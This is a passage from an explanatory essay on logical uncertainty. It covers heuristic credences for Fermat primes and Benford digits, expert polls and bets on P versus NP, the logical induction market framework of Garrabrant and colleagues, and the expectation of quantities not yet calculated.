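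Hacking's version blocks the argument because she hasn't worked out the implication, and Gaifman's blocks it if she can't refute the false parity claim within her deductive limits. In Lipman's theory, payoffs in impossible worlds have to match her actual choices, so if she wouldn't pay $500 million for the bet, its expected value to her isn't that high. Seidenfeld and colleagues still count her 0.5 credence in the false parity claim as incoherent, but raising her credence in winning to match it wouldn't reduce her rate of incoherence, because a bookmaker could still exploit her with a bet on the parity claim alone.

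The reasoner still needs to know what she would gain if the digit were different. The robot that guesses the last digit of the trillionth prime faces the same question, because it has no idea how good a world would be in which that prime ended in 1. *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least* takes the payoff from the terms of the bet instead. The robot likes cookies, it gets one if its guess is right, and its probabilities apply to getting the cookie. People treat coin tosses in the same way, without asking how good heads is in itself. (The trillionth prime is 29,996,224,275,833, so the winning guess is 3.)

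The principle of explosion can mislead a reasoner who works out payoffs from implications. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a program that knows its own source code and can take either a $5 or a $10 bill. It searches for proofs about what it would get from each choice. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

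Let S be the statement "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". If the program could find a proof of S, it would take the $5. "The program takes the $10" would then be false, and a false statement implies anything, including that the program gets $0, so S would be true. The program can prove all this. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of S would make S true, it can prove S. So if the program searches long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

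A person would avoid the mistake by noticing that the $10 bill is worth $10. But Demski and Garrabrant say it is an open problem how an agent should reason in general about an action it can prove it won't take.

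## Estimating the probability of an unproved statement

One common way to assign a credence to an unproved mathematical statement is to treat the objects it describes as if they were random. The Fermat numbers illustrate this method.

### Treating Fermat numbers as random

The Fermat numbers have the form Fₙ = 2^(2^n) + 1. The first five, F₀ to F₄, are the primes 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537. Nobody has found another prime Fermat number or proved that none exists.

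By the prime number theorem, a random number near N is prime with a chance of about 1/ln N, where ln N, the natural logarithm, is about 2.3 times the number of digits in N. The smallest undecided Fermat number is F₃₃, which has about 2.6 billion digits, so its chance is about one in six billion. Each later Fermat number has twice as many digits and therefore half the chance. The expected number of primes from F₃₃ onwards is twice the first chance:

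2 / (2^33 × ln 2) ≈ 3.4 × 10^−10.

The probability that there is at least one can't be higher than this.

But Fermat numbers are all odd, which doubles the estimate. Every prime factor of Fₙ is one more than a multiple of 2^(n+2), so F₃₃ has no prime factor below 34 billion. *Expect at most one billionth of a new Fermat Prime!* (Boklan and Conway, 2016) gives a rough formula for numbers without small factors. Applying it here raises the total to about 1.5 × 10^−8, more than forty times the first figure.

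Taking this correction further gives an absurd result. Suppose we treat Fₙ as a random choice from the numbers of its size whose prime factors *all* have the required form. By Boklan and Conway's estimates, more than half of those numbers are prime, and probably more than nine in ten, so there should be infinitely many Fermat primes. But F₅ to F₃₂ are all composite, and even if each had only a 50% chance of being prime, the chance of all 28 being composite would be about one in 270 million. Primes of the required form seem to divide Fermat numbers more often than they divide other numbers of the same size, which this version leaves out.

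Boklan and Conway conclude that the two effects nearly balance. They assume a strong form of the Riemann hypothesis and some other unproved regularities, and put the chance that Fₙ is prime at no more than about 4/2^n. From F₃₃ onwards, these bounds add up to 1/2^30, just under one billionth. Their calculation uses the fact that Fₙ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2^(2n). They note that using a higher power of 2 would give a smaller bound, so the exact figure depends partly on how they set up the model.

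In 2016 the smallest undecided cases were F₃₃, F₃₄, F₃₅, F₄₀ and F₄₁. FermatSearch (2025), a volunteer project, reports that Luigi Morelli found a 30-digit factor of F₄₀ in March 2021. The other four were still undecided at the end of 2025. F₃₆ to F₄₀ now all have known factors, but leaving them out lowers the bound by only about an eighth, because F₃₃ alone contributes half of it.

### What a random model can miss

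*An Amazing Prime Heuristic* (2021) points out that the same reasoning predicts infinitely many primes of the form 3^n − 1. The chance for each n is about 1/(n ln 3), and these chances add up without limit. But 3^n − 1 is always even, so the only prime of this form is 2.

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) estimates how many solutions to expect by chance. For a given a, about a^n whole numbers lie between a^n and 2a^n. About a of them have the form a^n + b^n with b no larger than a, and at most about a of them are nth powers. If the two properties are unrelated, the expected number with both is roughly a × a / a^n = 1/a^(n−2).

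For fourth powers and above, these expectations have a finite sum. For cubes they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, whose sum grows without limit, so the model predicts infinitely many solutions. But mathematicians have known since the eighteenth century that there are none.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* warns that its figures reflect only the uncertainty from chance, not the possibility of discovering that the events are correlated. With very small probabilities, this second uncertainty can matter more than the first. Suppose someone has a credence of one in a million that the Fermat numbers have an undiscovered property that makes another prime as likely as not. That alone adds 5 × 10^−7 to their credence in a new Fermat prime, more than 500 times Boklan and Conway's bound.

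### The first digit of 3↑↑↑3

A random model also gives credences for the first digit of 3↑↑↑3. That digit depends on the fractional part of the number's base-10 logarithm, which nobody can compute precisely enough. If the fractional part is below 0.301, the first digit is 1. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability of a first digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), a pattern known as *Benford's law*. The probability is 30.1% for a 1, 17.6% for a 2, and 4.6% for a 9.

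Mathematicians have proved that Benford's law holds in the long run for powers of 3. Its predictions are often very accurate, too. According to *The Surprising Accuracy of Benford's Law in Mathematics* (2019), 301,029,995 of the first billion powers of 2 begin with a 1, where the law predicts 301,029,995.66, and the counts for powers of 3 beginning with a 1 or a 2 are similarly close.

But 3↑↑↑3 is a power of 3 with a very unusual exponent. It belongs to the sequence of towers of threes, which starts at 3 and repeatedly replaces x with 3^x. *The Mathematics of Benford's Law* (2019) explains that sequences growing this fast obey Benford's law for almost every starting point, meaning that the law holds with probability 1 if the starting point is chosen at random from a continuous range. There are exceptions, such as towers of tens, which are always a 1 followed by zeros, and the result doesn't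 settle whether the law holds for a start at exactly 3. Even for the much slower sequence 2^(2^n), *A local Benford Law for a class of arithmetic sequences* (2018) lists whether the law holds as an open question.

A proof about towers of threes would give only the long-run share that begin with a 1, not the first digit of 3↑↑↑3 in particular. We assign 30% to that digit being a 1 because nobody knows a reason to favour any part of the range from 0 to 1 for the fractional part of the number's base-10 logarithm. For 10↑↑↑3, the right credence is 100%, because every tower of tens is a power of 10 and so begins with a 1.

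### Counting confirmed cases

Fermat conjectured that all the numbers Fₙ are prime. The first five are, but Leonhard Euler factored F₅ into 641 × 6,700,417 in 1732, as Scientific American's *Extrapolation Gone Wrong* recounts. Under the random model, F₅ had less than a one in ten chance of being prime, even when we double the chance because F₅ is odd.

Five cases are very few, but it isn't obvious how much a longer search should count for. In a forum discussion called *A Request for Open Problems*, one participant imagines the time before the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and supposes that someone has tested it for n up to 10^10 without finding a counterexample. To update on this, a reasoner needs the probability c that a counterexample would have turned up by then if the theorem were false. If her credence that it is false was p, it becomes

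p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

The search results don't supply c, which depends on where she expected the smallest counterexample to lie. The table starts from p = 1/2 and compares three assumptions about the smallest n with a counterexample, if there is one.

| Assumption about the smallest n | c | Credence in the theorem after the search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chance that it lies beyond any number M is 1/M | 1 − 10^−10 | about 1 − 10^−10 |
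| It is equally likely to have any number of digits up to 100 | 0.1 | about 0.53 |
| It is equally likely to have any number of digits up to 10^100 | 10^−99 | barely above 0.5 |

Another participant notes that if every possible counterexample is equally likely, any finite search covers a zero fraction of the possibilities and so provides no evidence. A third suggests that mathematicians commonly use a prior that falls off exponentially. One reply supports something like this, arguing that it would be very unusual for the smallest solution to such a simple equation to be extremely large.

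Some simple statements first fail at very large numbers. George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that, up to any limit above 1, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The smallest counterexample is 906,150,257, so a search up to 900 million would have found none.

The Mertens conjecture says that, among the whole numbers up to n with no repeated prime factor, the count of those with an even number of prime factors and the count of those with an odd number always differ by less than √n. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985, but nobody knows a specific counterexample. There is none up to 10^16, so checking every n up to 10^10 would not have shown that the conjecture is false.

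A random model would have been a better guide here. If coin tosses decided whether each of these numbers had an even or odd number of prime factors, the difference would be a random walk, which is certain to exceed √n eventually. This might take an extremely long time, because the walk's highest peaks exceed √n only by a factor that depends on log log n.

Skewes' number comes from a similar case. The number of primes up to x, written π(x), has a standard estimate li(x), which adds up 1/ln t, the approximate chance that a number near t is prime, over the range. The estimate is too high for every x up to 10^19. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low for some larger x, and that the order of the two switches infinitely often. Stanley Skewes showed in 1933 that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the first switch comes before e^(e^(e^79)). Later work found one near 1.4 × 10^316.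 The fluctuations in Littlewood's proof grow with the logarithm of the logarithm of the logarithm of x, which is about 1.3 at 10^19 and 1.9 at 10^316, so the confirmed cases span a very small range on that scale.

### Polls and bets on P versus NP

The question of whether BB(6) is larger than 3↑↑↑↑3 has no obvious random model and no list of smaller cases to check, so an outsider may have to rely on the opinions of people who have studied it.

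The best polling data concerns another problem, P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. "P = NP" means they can. The computer scientist William Gasarch has polled researchers three times, and Hemaspaandra and Gasarch give all the results in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*. The last column of the table below leaves out everyone who didn't choose a side.

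| Published (taken) | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | P ≠ NP among those who chose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 (2001) | 100 | 61 | 9 | 87% |
| 2012 (2011) | 152 | 126 | 12 | 91% |
| 2019 (2018) | 124 | 109 | 15 | 88% |

Among respondents who chose a side, the share who believed P ≠ NP hardly changed across the three polls. As a share of all respondents, it rose from 61% to 83% and then 88%, and *Guess Which Way?* (2024) takes this as a sign of increasing confidence. In the first poll, 22 people answered "don't know". The third used an online form with fixed answers, and Gasarch suspects that people felt obliged to pick one.

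The share of researchers who vote for a statement can differ from the probability they assign to it. If every researcher were 60% sure that P ≠ NP, all of them would vote for it. Among the respondents Gasarch counts as having thought seriously about the problem, 99% chose P ≠ NP, but he doesn't say how many there were. They have also read many of the same papers, so their votes are not independent evidence.

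Gasarch also asked people who believe P ≠ NP to imagine that trusted experts told them the problem had been solved, but not which way. Of the 89 who answered, 72 still guessed P ≠ NP and 17 switched to P = NP. Gasarch says he would switch too, because a fast algorithm could turn up tomorrow, while a proof that none exists seems a long way off.

The price in a betting market may not match traders' credence in a mathematical statement. Suppose a bet on whether P ≠ NP runs for twenty years and is void if nobody settles the question. A trader is 95% sure that P ≠ NP. She thinks a proof has a 2% chance of appearing in that time if she is right, and a fast algorithm has a 20% chance if she is wrong. The chance of a proof is then 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, and the chance of an algorithm is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. She should pay at most 0.019 / 0.029, or about 66 cents, for a ticket that pays a dollar if P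 ≠ NP.

The best-known wager in this area concerned a claimed proof rather than the conjecture itself. In August 2010, Vinay Deolalikar claimed to have proved that P ≠ NP. In *Putting my money where my mouth isn’t*, Aaronson promised to add $200,000 of his own if Deolalikar won the million-dollar Clay Millennium Prize for the proof. In *The ethics of scientific betting*, he later limited the offer to the period before January 1, 2019, and stressed that he was betting against a specific claimed proof. He expected P ≠ NP to be true. Nobody put up money on the other side, so the offer didn't set any odds. It shows only that he thought the expected cost was worth bearing. If he had given the proof a 1% chance of winning the prize, for example, that cost would have been $2,000.

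### Comparing credences with results

A person's credences are *calibrated* if about 70% of the statements she gives a credence of 0.7 turn out to be true, and likewise for other values. Checking this for mathematics requires recorded credences on many questions that have since been settled. *predicting when pnp is resolved* (2019) notes that there is little data on the odds for problems other than P versus NP.

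Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a related kind of estimate with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, a language model. They had it list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 were left. The average stated probability was 61.7%, but the model settled only 9 of them (10.3%). Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if settled, 0 if not), was 0.351. Lower scores are better, and giving 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

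The model's forecasts were more useful for ranking the problems than as probabilities. A randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time. Khaitan and colleagues point out that the model chose the problems itself and that some had similar solutions. The model was also forecasting whether it would settle a conjecture. A reasoner can be almost certain that a conjecture is true and have no hope of proving it, so poor forecasts of success don't show that credences in the conjectures would be badly calibrated.

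Testing those credences would require a fair sample of conjectures. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes a possible source, OpenConjecture, a dataset of conjectures from recent mathematics preprints. After two rounds of automatic filtering, one snapshot contained 1,924 conjectures that a language model had labelled as open. Someone could record credences in them now and compare those with the answers as they arrive, although the easier problems would probably be settled first.

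A sample of this size could show whether credences of 0.7 or 0.9 are reliable, but testing a credence of one in a billion, such as the bound on the probability of a new Fermat prime, would take billions of comparable statements with known answers.

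## Revising mathematical credences over time with logical induction

A random model or a poll of experts gives a reasoner an initial credence. As she calculates, she will prove some statements, refute others and notice patterns among the rest, and her credences should change accordingly. The best-developed theory of how they should change is *logical induction*, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. It treats credences as market prices and requires that no efficiently computable betting strategy can win unlimited money by trading at those prices.

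### Coherent credences that no program can compute

In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman studied credences that cover every sentence of a formal theory, such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers). In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) call such credences *coherent* if they meet two conditions. Here φ and ψ are any two sentences, and P(φ) is the credence in φ.

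- If the theory proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
- If the theory proves that φ and ψ can't both be true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

Gaifman showed that coherent credences are a weighted mixture of all the complete and consistent ways to fill in the truth values the theory leaves open. Coherent credences represent what a reasoner could believe after thinking forever.

No program can compute coherent credences for arithmetic. If one could, we could write another program, Q, that looks up the credence in the sentence "Q prints 0", then prints 1 if that credence is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Because Q always stops, its output is provable in arithmetic, so the credence in "Q prints 0" must be 1 if Q prints 0 and 0 if Q prints 1. But Q prints 1 when that credence is 1 and 0 when it is 0, so either case is a contradiction.

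A program can still produce a series of credences that approaches a coherent limit. Abram Demski described a way to do this in 2012, and *Inductive Coherence* uses a variant of it. The variant draws programs at random, favouring short ones, and treats each program's output as a list of sentences. If the sentences are consistent with the axioms and everything accepted so far, it accepts them. The credence in a sentence is the chance that the variant eventually accepts it.

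In 2013, Marcus Hutter and co-authors proposed a stronger requirement, that the credence in a statement about all numbers should approach 1 as the reasoner confirms its instances one by one. Will Sawin and Demski proved in the same year that no program can approximate credences that meet this requirement, are coherent in even a very weak sense, and avoid 0 and 1 for statements that the theory leaves open.

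A coherent limit is also a weak requirement, because a program could assign any credence to a theorem until it finds a proof and then jump to 1. *Inductive Coherence* therefore adds a condition on the credences along the way. Suppose some program can quickly print three lists of sentences, and for every n the theory proves that exactly one of the three nth sentences is true. The sum of the stage-n credences in those three sentences must then approach 1 as n grows, even if the proofs are far too long to find by stage n.

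For distant digits of π, this condition implies that the credences for the ten possible values of a digit should eventually add up to roughly 1, though it does not require each to be near 10%.

### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction does require that, as long as nobody can predict the digits. Its first component is a *deductive process*, which lists more theorems each day. On day n, for instance, it might list every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A "day" is a stage in a calculation, with no fixed length.

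Each day, every sentence has a price between 0 and 1. A share in a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true, like a ticket in a Dutch book. The reasoner's credence in a sentence φ on day n is its price that day, written Pₙ(φ).

A *trader* is a program that produces a formula each day for how many shares to buy or sell. Its running time on day n can be at most some fixed power of n. The formula may depend on all the prices so far, including today's, but it has to be continuous, so a tiny change in price can't make the order jump.

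Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of a day's trading. A trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, paying $2.47 overall. The four shares will pay $4, and the trader will owe $1 on the Goldbach share if the conjecture is true. It therefore profits either way, making 53 cents if the conjecture is true and $1.53 if it is false.

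Some sentences may stay undecided for a long time, so the theory values a trader's holdings in every *plausible world*, meaning every assignment of "true" and "false" that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems listed so far. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

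If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share a day. The trader would risk 50 cents a day until the theorem appeared on the list, and would then make 50 cents a day with no risk.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the theory proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ separately. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 altogether. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

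This criterion is weaker than a ban on every Dutch book. Some traders, like the bookmaker who knows the digit, have the right answer for a particular digit of π written into their code and can make money from it. The criterion allows this because the price moves to 0 or 1 after the deductive process settles that digit, which keeps their winnings from it finite.

### Finding prices that no trader can beat

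Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any deductive process, some program produces prices that satisfy the criterion. Their algorithm combines all efficient traders into one, then chooses prices that stop that trader from winning.

The algorithm first limits each trader to a budget by scaling down any order that could lose more than the budget in a plausible world. It then combines all the traders into one, including trader number k once for every whole-dollar budget b, with those orders multiplied by 2^(−k−b). The combined trader can lose at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is $2. If a single trader exploited the market, its scaled winnings would grow without limit while all the others together could lose at most $2, so the combined trader would exploit the market too.

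The algorithm has to choose prices to suit the combined trader's orders, but those orders depend on the prices. This circularity can be resolved with a rule that adjusts any trial set of prices. The rule raises each price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy at the trial prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell. It then replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. The rule is continuous because the orders are, and it turns one set of prices between 0 and 1 into another. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it therefore leaves at least one set of prices unchanged.

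At those prices, the combined trader can only leave a sentence alone, buy it for a dollar, or sell it for nothing. None of these can make a profit in any world.

Suppose there is one sentence and two traders. At price p, one trader buys 0.2 − p shares, which means that it sells if the price is above 20 cents. The other has half the weight and buys 0.05 − p shares. Their combined order is

(0.2 − p) + ½(0.05 − p) = 0.225 − 1.5p,

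which is zero when p is 15 cents. This is an average of the two traders' preferred prices, with twice as much weight on the first.

The exact prices may be irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through fractions until it finds prices that let the combined trader gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n. These gains total at most a dollar over all days, so neither the combined trader nor any trader in it exploits the market.

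Continuity also matters for sentences about their own prices, such as "today's price for this sentence is below 80 cents". If traders could buy whenever the price was below 80 cents and sell otherwise, no price would be stable. When orders vary continuously with the price, a stable price exists. With one such sentence for each day, the prices converge to 80 cents.

### Distant digits of π, day by day

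Let Sₙ be the sentence "the 2^n-th digit of π after the decimal point is a 7". Sₙ is quick to write down, but finding the digit seems to take at least about 2^n steps. Suppose for simplicity that the deductive process settles Sₙ on day 2^n, and that the price of Sₙ on day n is always 50 cents.

A trader could make money by selling shares in these sentences. To limit its risk, it sells one share at a time and waits for the answer before selling another.

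| Day of the sale | Sentence sold | Day the answer arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Digit 2 is a 7 | 2 |
| 2 | Digit 4 is a 7 | 4 |
| 4 | Digit 16 is a 7 | 16 |
| 16 | Digit 65,536 is a 7 | 65,536 |
| 65,536 | Digit 2^65536 is a 7 | 2^65536 |

Digits 2, 4 and 16 are 4, 5 and 2, so the trader keeps its 50 cents each time. If one digit in ten is a 7, it will eventually have to pay out on about a tenth of its sales, which leaves an average profit of 40 cents. Its winnings then grow without limit while its losses stay bounded, so these prices violate the criterion. The same strategy works against any price that keeps returning to a fixed margin above 10 cents, and a trader that buys instead of selling can exploit prices that are too low. The criterion therefore requires

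Pₙ(Sₙ) → 1/10 as n grows.

The price of S₂₀, the sentence about digit 1,048,576, might start at $0, because the algorithm gives that price to any sentence that doesn't appear in the day's orders. By day 20, it could be close to 10 cents if the prices already reflect the pattern. If the deductive process then listed a proof that the digit is odd, the price might rise to about 20 cents. Some time after day 1,048,576, it would settle near $0 or $1.

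The result for the whole family assumes that the 7s are *pseudorandom*. This means that no rule available to the traders picks out an infinite sequence of these digits in which the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten. If there were such a rule, some trader would use it, and the prices would have to reflect it. Nobody has proved that the 7s in π are pseudorandom.

### What the criterion guarantees

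Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of their other theorems in the same way, by describing a trader that could exploit the market if the theorem were false.

The price of every sentence approaches a limit, written P∞(φ). If a price kept falling below p − ε and then rising above p + ε, a trader could buy low, sell high and make at least 2ε on each swing. The limiting prices are coherent in Gaifman's sense, so the prices of theorems approach 1 and those of refuted sentences approach 0.

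If a program can efficiently list theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then a logical inductor's credence in φₙ on day n, written Pₙ(φₙ), approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proof of φₙ is far too long to find by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who sent him claims, often without proofs, that Hardy then tried to prove. After enough of them turned out to be true, Hardy had good reason to trust a new one before checking it.

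A similar theorem applies to programs that never halt. If a list of such programs can be generated efficiently, the credence that the nth program halts within f(n) steps approaches 0 as n grows, for any computable function f, including 3↑ⁿ3. A reasoner can therefore become nearly certain that a program late in the list won't halt within f(n) steps, even if she can't prove that it runs forever.

Suppose an efficient algorithm lists sentences that the theory can prove or disprove, and a logical inductor assigns a probability to the nth sentence on day n. Calibration means that if the share of true sentences among those given a probability near 80% approaches a limit, that limit is near 80%.

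The share of true sentences may never approach a limit, however. Suppose the sentences come in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each batch is assigned its own distant digit of π. All the sentences in a batch are true if its digit is even and false if it is odd. A credence of 50% in each sentence is reasonable. But each batch is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones combined, so the share of true sentences will keep swinging between high and low values, and a reasoner who assigns 50% will look badly calibrated most of the time.

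**Open-mindedness.** If the theory does not refute φ, then P∞(φ) > 0, and if it does not prove φ, then P∞(φ) < 1. This is because a trader could buy one share of φ when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on, without ever spending more than a dollar in total. If the price fell towards 0, the trader would end up with an unlimited number of shares, each worth a dollar in some plausible world.

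There is also a lower limit on how small the credence can be. If the theory does not refute φ, then

P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^−κ(φ),

where C is a fixed positive number and κ(φ) is a version of the Kolmogorov complexity of φ. These results apply only to the limit. On a particular day, the price of an unrefuted sentence can be 0.

Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but the theory can't prove it. The deductive process will eventually confirm it for each even number, but because logical induction is open-minded, its limiting credence in the conjecture will stay below 1. Logical induction therefore lacks the property that Hutter and co-authors wanted. Sawin and Demski's theorem shows that this is unavoidable, because the limiting credences have all the other properties in their list.

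Similarly, if arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so the limiting credence in its consistency is below 1. But for any computable function f, the credence on day n that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows.

**Prediction.** Solomonoff's prior is an example of a *universal semimeasure*, which assigns probabilities to strings of bits and allows the total to be less than 1. To compare it with P∞, add new sentences b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, about which the axioms imply nothing, and let them stand for the bits of an unknown string. If M is a universal semimeasure, there is a positive number C such that, for every finite string σ,

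P∞(σ) > C × M(σ).

Up to a constant factor, the limiting credences P∞ therefore predict observations at least as well as Solomonoff's prior M, and give at least as much probability to stories about enormous payoffs. The reverse inequality fails for every constant C, because P∞ gives positive probability to the set of complete, consistent extensions of arithmetic and M gives that set probability zero.

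Another theorem concerns revision directly. In the long run, today's credence in a sentence matches the credence that the reasoner expects to have later. If she expected more thinking to raise it, she should raise it now. (This requires a definition of expected value for quantities that nobody has calculated yet, which the next section explains.)

### How long "eventually" can take

None of these theorems constrains the prices on a given day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a market that satisfies the criterion will still satisfy it if someone changes the prices on any finite number of days, for example by setting every price to 0 on day 23. So two reasoners could both be following the theory even if one has a credence of 0.01 today that BB(6) is larger than 3↑↑↑↑3 and the other has a credence of 0.99.

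The trader that sold digits of π shows how slow the learning can be. It makes its first five sales by day 65,536 but can't make the sixth until day 2^65536, which Isles doubted was a number. Other traders could spread their money over many small bets instead of waiting. Even so, answers about distant digits become available only when the deductive process reaches them.

A better algorithm might converge faster, but no algorithm can have a computable bound on how long convergence takes. Suppose a formula gave, for every theorem and every confidence level below 100%, a day after which the theorem's price would stay above that level. We could then find out whether any sentence is provable by searching in parallel for a proof and for a price that is too low after the given day. One search would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence approaches a limit below 1 and so eventually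 stays below some confidence level. No such formula can exist, because no algorithm can decide which sentences are provable in arithmetic.

The theorem about patterns does not guarantee an accurate credence about BB(6). It does apply to the sequence of claims that BB(n) is larger than 3↑ⁿ⁻²3, for n = 3, 4, 5 and so on. The Busy Beaver function eventually outgrows every computable function, so all of these claims are true from some point on. Each true claim can be proved by running a suitable machine until it halts. The credence on day n in the claim about BB(n) therefore approaches 1, but the theorem allows any finite number of early mistakes, and the credence about BB(6) could be one of them.

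Garrabrant and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that a single claim belongs to many lists. For example, the claim that a program prints 17 on input 32 belongs with claims about its output on other inputs and with claims about other outputs for 32. Patterns in all of these lists influence the claim's price. This makes it more plausible that the price will be sensible before anyone can run the program, but it doesn't give a date by which that will happen.

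The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Each day, it tests possible prices against every combination of truth values for the sentences in that day's orders, and each additional independent sentence doubles the number of combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend it for practical use and compare it to Solomonoff's method, which no computer can carry out exactly. They point out that that method's basic idea, consulting many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones, is now common in statistics and machine learning.

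Their algorithm also doesn't choose which questions are worth thinking about, so Savage's bettor can't use it to decide whether a digit of π is worth calculating. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory also puts no upper bounds on what a reasoner with limited resources can achieve and gives no effective estimates of how much computation she will need for a task.

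### From credences to choices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar approach to decisions. The agent faces an endless series of choices. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It considers only the current reward, ignoring any effect on later choices.

The agent compares its own estimates with a set of *hypotheses*. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option for each choice and promises a reward for taking it. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

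- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent tests it infinitely often by following its recommendation, and the total reward in those tests falls short of the promises by an amount that grows without limit.

In other words, the agent may ignore an attractive promise only if the hypothesis has a bad record.

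Suppose that on day t the agent can either take a fixed reward x, which changes from day to day, or bet on the 2^t-th binary digit of π. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the fixed reward and promises exactly x. The reward always matches the promise, so the agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis, and its estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, the bet pays 0.5 on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis either. The same is true of hypotheses that recommend the bet and promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

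In the limit, the agent's estimates must therefore be at least the larger of x and 1/2. Because the agent can't overestimate on average, it must also earn that much. It can only do this by betting when x is below 1/2 and taking the fixed reward when x is above 1/2, with exceptions that become vanishingly rare.

The theory also covers choices where the payoff depends on what the agent decides. Suppose one option pays 1/2 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program takes the certain option in this same problem and 0 if it doesn't. A logically omniscient agent would know its own choice in advance. If it knew it would take the certain 1/2, the other option would be worth 1, and if it knew it would take the other option, that option would be worth 0. Either way it should switch, so no agent can be logically omniscient and choose optimally here. An agent that meets the two conditions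 learns to take the certain 1/2 and to expect 1/2.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent avoids Dutch books in the limit and that an agent with limited computing power can meet their conditions. They accept that their guarantees, like those of logical induction, hold only in the long run, and they argue that no theory could tell us what odds to offer a colleague on Goldbach's conjecture. Their results also don't apply to unbounded utilities, because every reward in their setting lies between 0 and 1.

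## Taking the expectation of a quantity not yet calculated

Logical induction gives a reasoner credences in statements, but an expected-value sum requires an average payoff. If the payoff depends on a calculation nobody has done, she has to work out the average from her credences in statements about the result, such as "it is more than a half".

### Averaging over possible results

Garrabrant and colleagues define this average for *logically uncertain variables*, which are descriptions that provably fit exactly one number, even if nobody knows which. Their example is the number that is 1 if infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 (the twin prime conjecture) and 0 otherwise. To keep the notation simple, they consider only variables that provably lie between 0 and 1.

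The obvious way to take the expectation of a number that hasn't been calculated can give an impossible result. Suppose the number is between 0 and 1. A reasoner divides that range into four equal intervals, multiplies the lower end of each by her credence that the number lies there, and adds up the results. If she hasn't yet worked out that the number has only one value, she might give each interval a credence of 0.9. Her expectation would then be 0.9 × (0 + 1/4 + 1/2 + 3/4) = 1.35, although the number can't be more than 1.

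Garrabrant and colleagues use thresholds instead. On day n, the expectation of X is

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n − 1)/n)].

A number such as 0.7 exceeds about 70% of evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1, so the share of thresholds that X exceeds is a good estimate of X. The formula averages the reasoner's credences that X exceeds each threshold. Since every credence is between 0 and 1, the average is too, however confused she is.

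Let X be one tenth of the googolth digit of π, and suppose that on day 4 she already gives each possible digit a credence of 1/10.

| Statement | Digits that make it true | Credence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X > 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.9 |
| X > 1/4 | 3 to 9 | 0.7 |
| X > 1/2 | 6 to 9 | 0.4 |
| X > 3/4 | 8 and 9 | 0.2 |

The credences add up to 2.2, so E₄(X) = 2.2/4 = 0.55. The ordinary average is 0.45, because the average digit is 4.5. The formula overestimates here because four thresholds are too coarse. With coherent credences, it can overestimate by up to 1/n but never underestimates. On day 10, the thresholds line up with the digits, and the same credences give exactly 0.45.

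### Properties that hold only in the limit

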